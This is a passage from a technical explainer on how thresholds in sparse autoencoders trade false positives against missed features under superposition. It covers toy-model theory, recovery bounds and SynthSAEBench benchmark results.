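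Replacing 1/m with the bound in the variance formula gives the smallest σ the network can achieve if features fire independently. For n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, this lowers σ only from 0.258 to 0.245. The reduction is larger when m is closer to n and negligible when n is far larger than m.

Real dictionaries also come close to the bound. Borobia and colleagues took 40 released weight matrices, including 24 sparse-autoencoder decoders, and calculated the least interference a linear readout of their directions could achieve. This minimum was 0.55% to 20% above the bound, compared with at most 0.05% for random directions. A 20% increase in variance raises σ by only about 10%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model came within 0.65% of the bound, so most of the excess seems to come from what the language model has learned. An autoencoder's own encoder may do worse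 than the best linear readout, and the calculation averages over all pairs of features, ignoring which ones tend to be active together.

### The best bias

Guo and colleagues use this variance to approximately solve the 2022 toy model for large networks. All features are equally important, and in the basic version all have the same firing rate p = E/n. They treat interference as normally distributed, with variance at the Welch bound, then look for the bias and direction length that minimise the squared error.

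Write the bias as −βσ, so that β measures the filter in standard deviations of interference. When σ is small, the average loss per feature is approximately

σ² × [F(β) + p + pκβ²]

Each term in the bracket has a separate source:

- F(β) comes from inactive features. It is the mean square of whatever part of a standard bell curve lies above β, which is the interference that gets past the filter.
- The second term, p, is the interference that remains on active features.
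- The third, pκβ², is the distortion caused by subtracting the bias from correct outputs. Here κ is the variance of the strengths divided by their mean square, or 1/4 for strengths from 0 to 2.

Longer directions can compensate for the bias at one strength, as in the pentagon. If all active features had the same strength, κ would be zero and, to this order, the compensation would be complete, but some distortion remains when strengths vary.

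As β rises, F(β) falls roughly like e^(−β²/2), while the distortion grows slowly. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about 1/p to 1, so the balance is near the point where e^(−β²/2) has dropped to about p. Solving for β gives

β ≈ √(2 ln(1/p))

This is correct to leading order for small p, but it becomes accurate only when p is extremely small. For p = 0.005, the formula gives 3.26, while solving the full equation numerically gives about 2.37. Even for a feature active on one input in a million, the formula gives 5.3 and the full solution is about 4.4. The formula is a better guide to how the filter should change with the firing rate than to the filter's exact level.

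At β = 2.37, about half of the loss comes from distortion, more than a third from interference on active features, and only 13% from false outputs. As features get rarer, distortion accounts for nearly all of it, and the average loss per feature approaches

2V × E² ln(n/E) / (nm)

where V is the variance of the strengths. Doubling the feature density therefore nearly quadruples the loss, because twice as many features are active and each receives twice the interference variance. Doubling the width m halves the loss.

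### The width at which every feature fits

A network can also leave a feature out. Its output for that feature is then essentially zero, which adds p times the feature's mean squared strength to the loss at any width. Storing the feature adds less loss only if the network is wide enough.

Comparing the two costs for a single feature gives a break-even width of ½E ln(n/E) for strengths from 0 to 2. But each additional stored feature also interferes with all the others. Guo and colleagues show that this doubles the width at which storing every feature minimises the loss:

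m* = E ln(n/E)

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, m* is about 265. The same expression, up to a constant, is well known in compressed sensing, where researchers study how few measurements are enough to recover a signal with few nonzero entries.

The researchers tested the theory by training toy models with 10,000 features for 30,000 steps. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, although all were equally frequent and important. The first group's directions had length around one, and the second group's had length nearly zero. As the width m increased, more features joined the first group, and with E = 50 all of them had joined by m = 350. Below the transition, the loss grew about linearly with E and changed little with m. Above it, the loss grew about quadratically with E and fell as 1/m, as predicted.

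Above the transition, the predicted loss was slightly too high because the trained networks' interference had fewer large positive values than a bell curve. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the toy model's loss without such an approximation, but the bounds are tight only for very sparse inputs.

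The transition also limits what a threshold can do. A feature whose direction vanishes produces no reading of its own, so no threshold can detect it.

### Frequent features get more room

Real features differ in how often they fire, so Guo and colleagues also trained models in which the firing rate fell gradually from the most common feature to the rarest. In one set of these models, with E = 10, the most common feature fired about five times as often as the average feature.

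Each feature has a share of the m dimensions, and the shares add up to m. The variance of the interference on a feature is roughly inversely proportional to its share. In the trained models, more frequent features had larger shares, shorter direction vectors and biases closer to zero. The theory predicted all three trends but overestimated their size.

A frequent feature can thus have a lower threshold, both because its σ is smaller and because the threshold can be a smaller multiple of σ. The multiple changes slowly with frequency. By the leading-order formula, a feature active on 5% of inputs needs a threshold of 2.4σ, and one active a hundred times less often, on 0.05%, needs 3.9σ. The likelihood-ratio rule also gives frequent features lower thresholds, but here the result follows from squared error alone, without counting false positives or misses.

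This is an argument for giving each latent its own threshold, as JumpReLU does. Some indirect evidence suggests that features in real dictionaries have unequal room. On Borobia and colleagues' measure of how unevenly features share the dimensions, the released matrices scored 0.09 to 0.47, compared with at most 0.02 for random directions. These scores don't show whether the features with more room are the frequent ones.

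Rare features are the last to be stored. In the toy models, making the firing rates more uneven increased the width needed to store all the features, even though it lowered the loss.

### A worked example

What would such a threshold do to a single latent? The following figures are a rough estimate, not a result from the paper. They assume 10,000 equally frequent features with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 2, interference that follows a bell curve at the Welch bound, and encoder directions that match the features exactly. The latents use a jump, with the leading-order formula as their threshold:

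θ = σ√(2 ln(1/p))

| E | m | σ | θ | Firings missed | False positives per input | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.245 | 0.80 | 40% | 5.6 | 84% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.346 | 1.05 | 53% | 12 | 80% |
| 50 | 4,000 | 0.100 | 0.33 | 16% | 5.6 | 88% |

Firing strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so a threshold of θ misses about θ/2 of firings. Interference changes this share little because it pushes about as many readings above the threshold as below it.

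Doubling E raises σ by 41% but θ by only 32%, because each feature is now less rare and needs slightly less filtering. If E doubles because the network stores twice as many features, each as rare as before, this reduction in filtering does not apply, so θ rises to 1.16 and misses 58% of firings.

Quadrupling the width more than halves the misses. The number of false positives doesn't change, because the threshold is still 3.26σ. Each latent fires falsely on less than 0.06% of the inputs where its feature is absent, but with 9,950 absent features, that adds up to between five and six false positives per input.

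### Why a jump can sit higher than a bias

The theory of Guo and colleagues is about a subtractive bias. A jump doesn't shrink correct outputs, so its best position is different.

For a jump, squared error is lowest where the feature's mean true strength is half the reading, as in the earlier calculation with λ = 0. With evenly spread strengths, that is the reading at which the feature is equally likely to be present or absent, so the same threshold also gives the fewest errors. If strengths range from 0 to A and the threshold is well inside that range,

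θ = σ√(2 ln((1 − p)/p) + 2 ln(A/(σ√(2π))))

The first term under the root is nearly the same as in the leading-order formula. The second accounts for how thinly the feature's own readings are spread compared with the interference. In the example with E = 50 and m = 1,000, the threshold rises from 3.26σ to 3.60σ, which equals 0.88.

In 1994 the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed an even higher threshold for removing noise from n measurements, the "universal threshold" of σ√(2 ln n). They chose it so that, when n is large, even the largest of n pure noise values will probably fall below it. It has the same form as √(2 ln(1/p)), but with n in place of n/E, so it doesn't depend on how many features are active.

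Here are all four for the same network, with "best" meaning the lowest squared error:

| Filter | Cutoff | Firings missed | False positives per input | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best subtractive bias | 2.37σ = 0.58 | 29% | 88 | 29% |
| σ√(2 ln(1/p)) | 3.26σ = 0.80 | 40% | 5.6 | 84% |
| Best jump | 3.60σ = 0.88 | 44% | 1.6 | 95% |
| σ√(2 ln n) | 4.29σ = 1.05 | 53% | 0.09 | 99.6% |

The best bias allows far more false positives than the best jump. Most of these false positives are small, with an average output of about 0.08, so they add little squared error. A stronger bias would filter out more of them, but it would also distort every correct output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected the same of ReLU autoencoders.

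The universal threshold suits a user who wants almost no false positives on any input. The leading-order formula lets through more false positives as more features are present, here about one for every nine features. None of the four comes close to detecting every feature present, because features with strengths near zero are as common as strong ones and their readings look like interference.

### What one thresholding step can recover

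A cleaner test is to remove the weak activations. Two papers from 2026 study when a single thresholding step finds exactly the set of active features, if each feature is either off or on at strength 1.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the toy model's recovery step with fixed directions. For features that fire independently, they set each bias to minus one half of the feature's squared length, minus the average interference it receives. If the directions have length one, this puts the cutoff halfway between the typical readings for "off" and "on". The step works if the interference on every feature differs from its average by less than 0.5. They bound the probability that this fails for one feature, then sum the bounds over all n features.

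If the directions are evenly spread and no two overlap much, this guarantees the right set with high probability as long as E is small compared with m/ln n. But the constants are conservative. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, even if no overlap exceeded the Welch minimum of 0.03, the theorem would guarantee success on 95% of inputs only if at most 4.7 features were active on average.

The guarantee is much weaker if it has to hold for every possible combination of active features. For each feature, the largest interference that can occur in its absence must be smaller than the lowest reading that can occur in its presence. With directions of length one, this works for any k active features exactly when, for every feature,

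(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring the sign) < 1

If a feature has fewer overlaps of one sign than the sum requires, the missing ones count as zero. In the triangle from 2022, for example, every overlap is −0.5, so two active features give 0 + 0.5, which is below 1, but three give 0 + 1, which is not. At most two can therefore be active safely. In the pentagon from the same year, two active features already give 0.618 + 0.809, which is above 1, so only one at a time is safe. These limits match the ones found earlier by working through the cases.

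Even when directions are spread as evenly as possible, the number of active features that can always be recovered grows only as √m. A typical input can be much easier than the worst one. With 50 features in 25 dimensions and all overlaps equal to 1/7 in size, Ivanitskiy and colleagues can guarantee recovery for at most three active features, but in an example they plot, a cutoff of 6/7 correctly identifies six.

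### Many decisions from one vector

An autoencoder's latents all read the same activation vector, so their errors are not independent. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions a vector needs for many threshold decisions to be correct at once. They assume random directions and exactly E active features, all at strength 1.

With about n inactive features, the highest false reading is typically near σ√(2 ln n), which is the universal threshold again. With E active features, the lowest correct reading is near 1 − σ√(2 ln E). A threshold can separate them only if the first number is below the second. Since σ² is about E/m, this requires a width of about

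m = E(√(2 ln E) + √(2 ln(n − E)))²

The best threshold lies midway between the highest reading from an absent feature and the lowest from a present one. It is above one half because absent features far outnumber present ones, so their most extreme reading is further from their mean. At exactly this width, the likelihood-ratio rule with the same σ and p also gives this threshold.

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, the formula gives about 2,500 dimensions and a threshold of 0.61. A threshold fixed at one half would need about 3,700 dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the best threshold allows about 22 active features, and a threshold of one half allows about 14. These figures are leading-order approximations.

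In the earlier example, with E = 50, storing all 10,000 features reduces the loss once the network has about 265 dimensions. Reading them all correctly with one threshold step takes roughly ten times as many dimensions, even when every active feature is at full strength. A network with 1,000 dimensions can therefore gain from storing every feature, but a sparse autoencoder that reads each feature with a single threshold will make errors on most inputs, wherever the thresholds are set.

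The threshold's position still matters a great deal near the limit. Li and colleagues simulated a harder task in which, for every possible pair of features, a unit has to detect whether both are active. Without interference, the unit's reading is 0, 1 or 2. They used 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, in 369,072 dimensions. With the threshold at 1.5, every answer was right for only 2 of 4,096 simulated inputs. With the threshold at about 1.60, every answer was right for 3,984 of them.

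In the same task, average error can be misleading because errors come in batches. One unusually high reading for an absent feature affects every pair that contains it. In a wider network with the threshold at 1.5, 96% of simulated inputs were entirely correct, but the expected number of wrong answers per input was 2.26. The few inputs that failed must therefore have averaged dozens of errors each. At a smaller width, with a better threshold, 85% of inputs had at least one error although the expected share of wrong answers was below one in 10²¹.

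For detecting single features, this gap between the two criteria disappears to leading order, because the width that makes every detection correct on nearly all inputs also brings the expected number of errors close to zero. But most inputs can still contain errors when the average error rate is tiny, as with the 0.06% rate in the worked example.

### Which features count towards E

Li and colleagues also consider a vector that carries content none of the decisions concern, such as features from another dictionary. This content adds to the variance of the interference exactly as the tracked features do, but it doesn't add to the logarithms, which depend only on how many features the decisions cover. If all active features are equally strong and a quarter of them are tracked, the required width is four times what it would be without the other content.

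For a sparse autoencoder, E in the variance formula must therefore include active features that have no latent of their own. An autoencoder's L0 can be well below the number of active features, because some features have no latent and existing latents miss weak firings. Suppose 200 features are active but only 50 latents fire. Estimating σ from L0 would then give half its true value, so a threshold intended to be 3.26σ would actually be 1.63σ. A latent would then fire on about 5% of the inputs where its feature is absent, instead of less than 0.06%.

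## 2026: false positives and misses measured against known features

The error rates so far come from formulas that assume a latent's direction and the shape of its interference. Counting the false positives and misses of a trained autoencoder requires data with known features. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, provides such data at large scale.

The best autoencoder tested had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88. Supervised detectors that also use one direction and one threshold per feature averaged 0.974, so a fixed threshold can work well on this data if the direction is right. Poor directions and excess firings both seem to lower the autoencoders' scores, but the benchmark only partly separates their effects.

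### Why the features have to be planted

Labels on text are a poor substitute for known features. When a latent's firing contradicts the label, it may not be a detection error, as with the Arabic latent of 2023. Misses are even harder to count, because counting them requires a list of every place the feature appears.

With planted features, a program decides which features are active before it builds the activation vector. For each input, the SynthSAEBench program works in three steps:

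- It picks the active features. The specified firing rates fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
- It draws a strength for each active feature from a bell curve. The mean falls gradually from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and the standard deviation is typically about 0.6.
- It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a small constant vector.

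The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. The program arranges 10,880 of these features in 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, so that there are fewer latents than features, as they assume is the case in language models. They report on the benchmark's website that about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active on average. The nine or so other active features usually have no latent of their own but still cause interference.

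For each latent and its best-matching feature, the benchmark combines precision P and recall R into one score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so a latent for a rare feature counts as much as one for a common feature.

### How strong is the interference?

The activation vectors have an average length of 28, so their typical projection onto a random direction is 28/√768, or about 1. This is only an estimate of the interference, but the variance formula from the previous section gives about the same value.

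The 4,096 most common features have mean strengths between 4.75 and 5, almost five times the estimated interference. Fewer than 0.1% of a typical feature's firings are weaker than 3. A single interfering feature is also unlikely to cause a false positive. The average feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15, so even the feature it overlaps most adds only about 0.7 to the reading at full strength.

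Detection should therefore be fairly easy. For a feature with mean strength 4.9 that is active on 0.6% of inputs (the average rate for the 4,096 most common features), the threshold with the fewest errors is about 3.5 if the latent reads exactly along the feature's direction. This threshold misses 11% of the feature's appearances and has a precision of 95%, which gives an F1 of 0.92.

Language models may be harder than the benchmark. *Sparse but Wrong* favoured an L0 close to 200 for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. If 200 features are active in that model's 2,304 dimensions, interference would be about 1.4 times as large relative to feature strength as it is in the benchmark. Real features may also fire weakly much more often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test that a method should pass before anyone expects it to work on a language model.

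### Precision and recall as L0 rises

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. As L0 increased, recall rose and precision fell. Across all methods and L0 values, the plotted precision ranges from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 and recall from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, so the methods differ more in their false positives than in their misses.

Simple counting explains part of the trade-off. Suppose each latent stands for a different one of the 4,096 most common features, of which 25 are active on average. At an L0 of 15, the latents can detect at most 15 of those 25, so pooled recall cannot exceed 60%. At an L0 of 45, at least 20 of the 45 firings must be wrong, so pooled precision cannot exceed 56%. The benchmark's averages can exceed these limits because they give every latent equal weight, regardless of how often it fires.

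The table shows the website's scores for two L0 values. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and their matched features, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | Alignment at L0 20 | Alignment at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 |
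| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 |

Matryoshka autoencoders use the same selection rule as BatchTopK but a different loss. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, as do the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This encourages the earliest latents to learn common, general features. A fifth method, matching pursuit, reconstructed the data best but had the lowest F1.

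Raising L0 from 20 to 25 in JumpReLU lowered F1 by 0.09 but slightly improved alignment. Since the decoder directions were no worse, the extra firings are the more likely cause of the drop. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a follow-up study, gives the same explanation. F1 fell throughout the L0 range from 15 to 45 for JumpReLU, BatchTopK and the L1 method, but peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka.

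Surprisingly, 25 firings are too many even when 25 features with latents are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to feature absorption. If the latent for "golden retriever" also contains the direction for "dog", it can reconstruct both features by itself, and the latent for "dog" then doesn't fire on golden retrievers. This is a miss for "dog" and reduces the number of useful firings. An autoencoder that must still reach an L0 of 25 probably makes up the difference with false positives.

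JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well, although only JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. This suggests that learning separate thresholds adds little here. It doesn't show that all features can share one cutoff, because BatchTopK latents still have their own biases.

JumpReLU's performance also depends on its initial values. In runs based on Anthropic's training method, it did slightly worse than BatchTopK at high L0, and the default initial values left about 200 of the 4,096 latents dead. Raising the initial threshold and the initial length of the latents' directions to 0.5 fixed most of this. However, *Sparse but Wrong* found that JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at high L0 on Gemma 2 2B.

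### How well a direction and a threshold can do

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and compares it with a cutoff, so it makes the same kind of decision as a latent. But it is trained on labels that show when the feature is present. The researchers tried 499 cutoffs for each probe and kept the one with the highest F1 on a separate validation set.

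The probes had an average precision of 98.0% and an average recall of 96.8%. If every feature matched these averages, the probes would find about 24 of the 25 active features on a typical input and produce about one false positive for every two inputs. Their accuracy of 99.98% is not very informative, because a detector that never fires would be 99.4% accurate for a feature active on 0.6% of inputs.

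The probes also do better than the F1 of 0.92 estimated above for a latent that reads along the feature's true direction. They do better on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, too. Given one random input with the feature and one without it, the probes score the first higher 99.987% of the time, compared with an estimated 99.93% for the latent. The probes' directions are therefore probably better for detection than the features' own. They can overlap less with features that often interfere, and they can use related features as evidence, since a child is never active without its parent.

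The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 thus reflects both the probes' better directions and their better cutoffs. Tuning a trained autoencoder's cutoffs might narrow the gap, but these scores alone don't show by how much.

### Wider strengths, more firings, fewer dimensions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the data. In the experiment most informative for choosing a threshold, they made each feature's strength vary more. For every method, this improved the alignment of the learned directions but lowered F1. Their explanation is that strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

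The table repeats the earlier estimate for several versions of the data. These are calculations, not benchmark results. They assume that each latent reads along its feature's true direction and use the threshold that gives the fewest errors.

| Version of the data | Interference | Threshold | Firings missed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 3.47 | 11% | 95% | 0.92 |
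| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 1.00 | 3.47 | 21% | 95% | 0.86 |
| Firing rates halved | 0.71 | 2.90 | 2% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Firing rates 50% higher | 1.22 | 3.90 | 23% | 91% | 0.83 |
| 256 dimensions | 1.75 | 5.67 | 66% | 77% | 0.47 |
| 1,536 dimensions | 0.71 | 2.83 | 1% | 99% | 0.99 |

With more variable strengths, the best threshold stays the same but the share of missed firings almost doubles. About one firing in ten is now weaker than 3, compared with fewer than one in a thousand before. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these firings but add a larger number of false positives. Because F1 drops even at the best threshold, the drop is not a sign that training has put the threshold in the wrong place.

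Halving the firing rates makes each feature rarer but also reduces interference, and in the estimate the lower interference has a much larger effect. In the experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scaled the autoencoders' L0 in proportion to the firing rates and found broadly the same ranking of methods as before.

They also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions the features overlap more, and every method except matching pursuit reconstructed less of the data's variance. The autoencoders' L0 stayed at 25, which is probably too high when there are few dimensions. In the estimate for 256 dimensions, only about 11 latents would fire per input at the best thresholds, roughly nine of them correctly. Forcing 25 to fire would remove some misses but add many more false positives. Part of any drop in F1 at 256 dimensions would then come from the fixed L0 rather than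 from interference that no threshold could filter out.

### Threshold, direction or too few latents

A latent can make errors because its threshold or direction is wrong, or because the autoencoder has too few latents. Each cause has a different remedy, so it matters which one produces the most errors.

No threshold helps if a latent's direction is wrong enough. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent's direction is the sum of the two feature directions, so its reading is 1 when either feature is active alone at strength 1. Every threshold on that latent therefore accepts both features or rejects both. The second latent never fires. Training can get stuck there because the gradient is zero, even though a correct solution would have a lower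 loss.

Tang and colleagues found, as *Sparse but Wrong* did, that a sparse autoencoder can learn wrong directions and still have a low loss. In their test with four known features, one solution had almost no reconstruction error, but its directions matched none of the features. They prove that the problem has many solutions when there are more latents than features. The proof doesn't directly apply to SynthSAEBench, which has fewer latents than features, but the benchmark's scores also show that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better feature detection. At an L0 of 25, JumpReLU explained 79.5% of the variance and Matryoshka 77.9%, although Matryoshka's F1 was much higher.

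The comparison between BatchTopK and Matryoshka comes closest to isolating the effect of direction. At an L0 of 25, both have the same number of latents, the same selection rule and the same average number of firings. Only the loss differs, and F1 rises from 0.732 with BatchTopK to 0.879 with Matryoshka. Better directions are the most plausible reason, because alignment also rises and the Matryoshka loss discourages absorption. The biases can also change, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate direction.

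Having too few latents seems to matter less for detection than one might expect. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a March 2026 blog post by one of the benchmark's creators, describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better autoencoders. With the same 4,096 latents, the resulting design had an F1 of 0.97, about equal to that of the probes. It uses a more elaborate encoder than a single reading and threshold, and several changes to training.

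Having too few latents still limits how well the decoder directions align with the true features. When the benchmark's creator trained a decoder for 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, so that every firing was correct, alignment reached only about 0.87. This is probably because the decoder is also trained to reconstruct the remaining 12,288 features and mixes some of them into its directions.

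These results may not carry over to language models. The search optimised the score on a single synthetic dataset, and some of the gain may be specific to that dataset, according to the post. The new encoder seemed to fail on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and its benefit at gentler settings was hard to distinguish from noise.

The threshold is the hardest cause to isolate. Comparing L0 values doesn't isolate it, because each value comes from a separately trained autoencoder whose directions may also differ. A direct test would keep a trained autoencoder's encoder and decoder fixed and measure precision and recall while varying each latent's threshold. The benchmark includes this kind of test for the supervised probes, with 499 cutoffs. Doing the same for an autoencoder's latents would show how much F1 improves when only the thresholds change.

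A commenter on the blog post describes something similar. Their AI agents designed an autoencoder with an F1 of 0.989. After the normal encoding, it removes about a third of the firing latents, those that don't improve the reconstruction enough. This suggests that many false positives can be corrected after training while the directions stay fixed. But whether a latent is removed depends on what the other latents reconstruct, so changing the latents' thresholds might not work as well.

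### Why language-model benchmarks can miss a bad threshold

When the true features are unknown, researchers have to compare autoencoders by indirect scores. In his May 2026 study, Chanin checked the main scores in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for autoencoders on language models. He scored the same autoencoder repeatedly, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the true F1 and alignment of 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench.

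Two of the scores failed badly. Both measure what happens to a classifier when certain latents are switched off:

- **Spurious correlation removal** tests whether switching off latents can make a biased classifier ignore an irrelevant property, such as gender when it should identify a profession. At the standard setting, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, with the correct output for every feature it tracks, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.
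- **Targeted probe perturbation** tests whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for related classes intact. At the standard setting it had almost no correlation with alignment. At higher settings the score got worse as training went on.

Sparse probing, which *Sparse but Wrong* also used, was more reliable. On the synthetic data, its classifiers' accuracy agreed reasonably well with alignment but much less with F1. When the classifiers used 16 latents to recognise a single feature, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99%, and the rank correlation between accuracy and F1 was −0.22.

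Chanin's explanation is that the classifier can learn its own threshold for each latent. If a latent fires on weak interference, the classifier can ignore its low outputs and rely on the high ones. But it cannot recover values below the latent's threshold, because the autoencoder has already set them to zero. Sparse probing therefore tolerates thresholds that are too low especially well. When a threshold is too high, the classifier has to find the lost information in other latents.

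The test data also make false positives look rarer, because half of the test inputs contain the feature, whereas a typical feature in the benchmark is active on only 0.6% of inputs. At that rate, a detector that is correct on 99% of inputs with the feature and 99% of those without it would have a precision of only about 37%.

Sparse probing can also make a useless autoencoder look passable. Chanin replaced the weights of a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with random ones and chose a single threshold that kept L0 at about 125. Accuracy on a reduced version of the test fell from 86% to 74%, and he warns that someone could mistake the lower score for a weak but meaningful result. An ordinary L0 and a moderate probing score together are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder detects anything in particular.

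Small improvements to a threshold would be hard to confirm with these benchmarks. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, each trained with three random seeds, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A change that reduces false positives but slightly worsens reconstruction could therefore appear to make the autoencoder worse.

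## What one fixed threshold cannot do

A JumpReLU latent uses the same threshold on every input, and so does a gated latent, since its gate is equivalent to a JumpReLU threshold. But interference depends on which other features are active, so it changes from input to input. An encoder that took those features into account could in principle correct many errors that a fixed threshold causes.

In experiments, such encoders help most when they already have the correct feature directions. A more flexible encoder that also has to learn the directions can fit the interference. Some interference is not random noise, which affects where even a fixed threshold should go.

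### The same reading from three inputs

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.8, −0.6). A overlaps by 0.8 with both B and C, far more than is typical in a large network. The table shows the readings for three inputs, each with one active feature.

| Input | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
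| B at 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| C at 1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1 |

The reading for A is always 0.8, so with a fixed threshold its latent fires on all three inputs or on none. Knowing which neighbours are active, if any, is enough to tell whether A is present. If B is active at strength 1, it accounts for the whole reading of 0.8, so A is absent. If B and C are both absent, only A can have produced the reading. The threshold for A would have to be above 0.8 in the first case and below it in the second.

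A TopK autoencoder that keeps only the largest reading gets all three inputs right, because its cutoff depends on the other readings. But it keeps the same number of readings for every input, no matter how many features are active.

The number of active features also affects the interference. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and 50 active features, a threshold of 0.80 gave 5.6 false positives per input. By the same formula, the same threshold gives about 0.02 on an input with 25 active features and about 105 on one with 100.

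Inputs with an extreme number of active features would be very rare if features fired independently, but correlations between features make that number vary more. Guo and colleagues tested this in toy models with an average of 20 active features. In models wide enough to store every feature, the loss rose roughly in proportion to the variance of the number of active features, at least while that variance was small.

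### One hyperplane per latent

Turning A's encoder direction does not help either. A latent fires when e·a + b is above θ, so the boundary between firing and not firing is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. A at 0.8 is the point (0.8, 0), halfway between B at 1 and C at 1, so any line that puts it on the firing side also puts at least one of those two points there.

In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this limit on clusters of points in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others. Their alternative, SpaDE, uses the distance between the activation vector and a learned point for each latent. This is equivalent to a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases change with the input. SpaDE's F1 was high for that cluster too.

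How much the limit matters depends on the data. It can't be the main problem on SynthSAEBench, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's supervised probes also use one hyperplane per feature and had a much higher average F1 than any autoencoder in that study.

### A proof about one-step encoders

Sparse coding, an older method, solves a separate optimisation problem for each input to find a small set of features that reconstructs it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one encoder for all inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

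O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear step followed by a ReLU always has a gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. They assume that there are enough dimensions for an ideal method to recover every strength. The proof works by contradiction:

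- Suppose the encoder is always right. When only feature 1 is active, its latent's reading equals its strength, and every other reading is zero or negative.
- When features 1 and 2 are both active, their readings add up, because the encoder is linear before the ReLU. Latent 1 can still output the correct strength only if feature 2 adds exactly zero to its reading. The same applies to every pair.
- With n features, the readings for the n single-feature inputs therefore form a matrix with the strengths on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is n. But all the readings come from an m-dimensional vector, so the rank cannot exceed m, which is smaller than n.

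The argument also applies to JumpReLU, although the paper does not discuss this. A JumpReLU latent outputs its reading unchanged above the threshold, so any interference in the reading still makes the output strength wrong.

This result only rules out recovering the exact strengths for every allowed combination of features. A fixed threshold can still detect the right features with the wrong strengths, as the triangle from 2022 does when two features are equally strong. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show that one thresholding step can be right on most inputs if few enough features are active.

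A better encoder could still bring a large gain. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million features with 100 active at once. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with the best nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with a linear readout. These figures come from scaling formulas with the constants set to one, and recovery in the paper's simulations needed about twice the nonlinear figure. The earlier formula for one thresholding step gives about 6,900 dimensions if all active features are equally strong. By these estimates, a network with 4,096 dimensions would hold enough information to identify the active features, but a single threshold per feature could not reliably identify them.

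### Does a better encoder help in practice?

O'Neill and colleagues compared one-step encoders with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have additional layers, and with methods that optimise the strengths separately for each input. Most of their tests used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the true and estimated strengths.

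- When the encoders trained directly on the true strengths, the best MLP's correlation was about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder's.
- When the methods had the true feature directions but not the strengths, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the one-step encoder. Optimising each input separately, starting from the autoencoder's output, scored highest.
- When the methods had neither, MLPs had only a slight advantage, and sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest.

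The first gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time. The comparison may unfairly favor sparse coding, because the true strengths could be negative and a ReLU latent cannot output a negative number.

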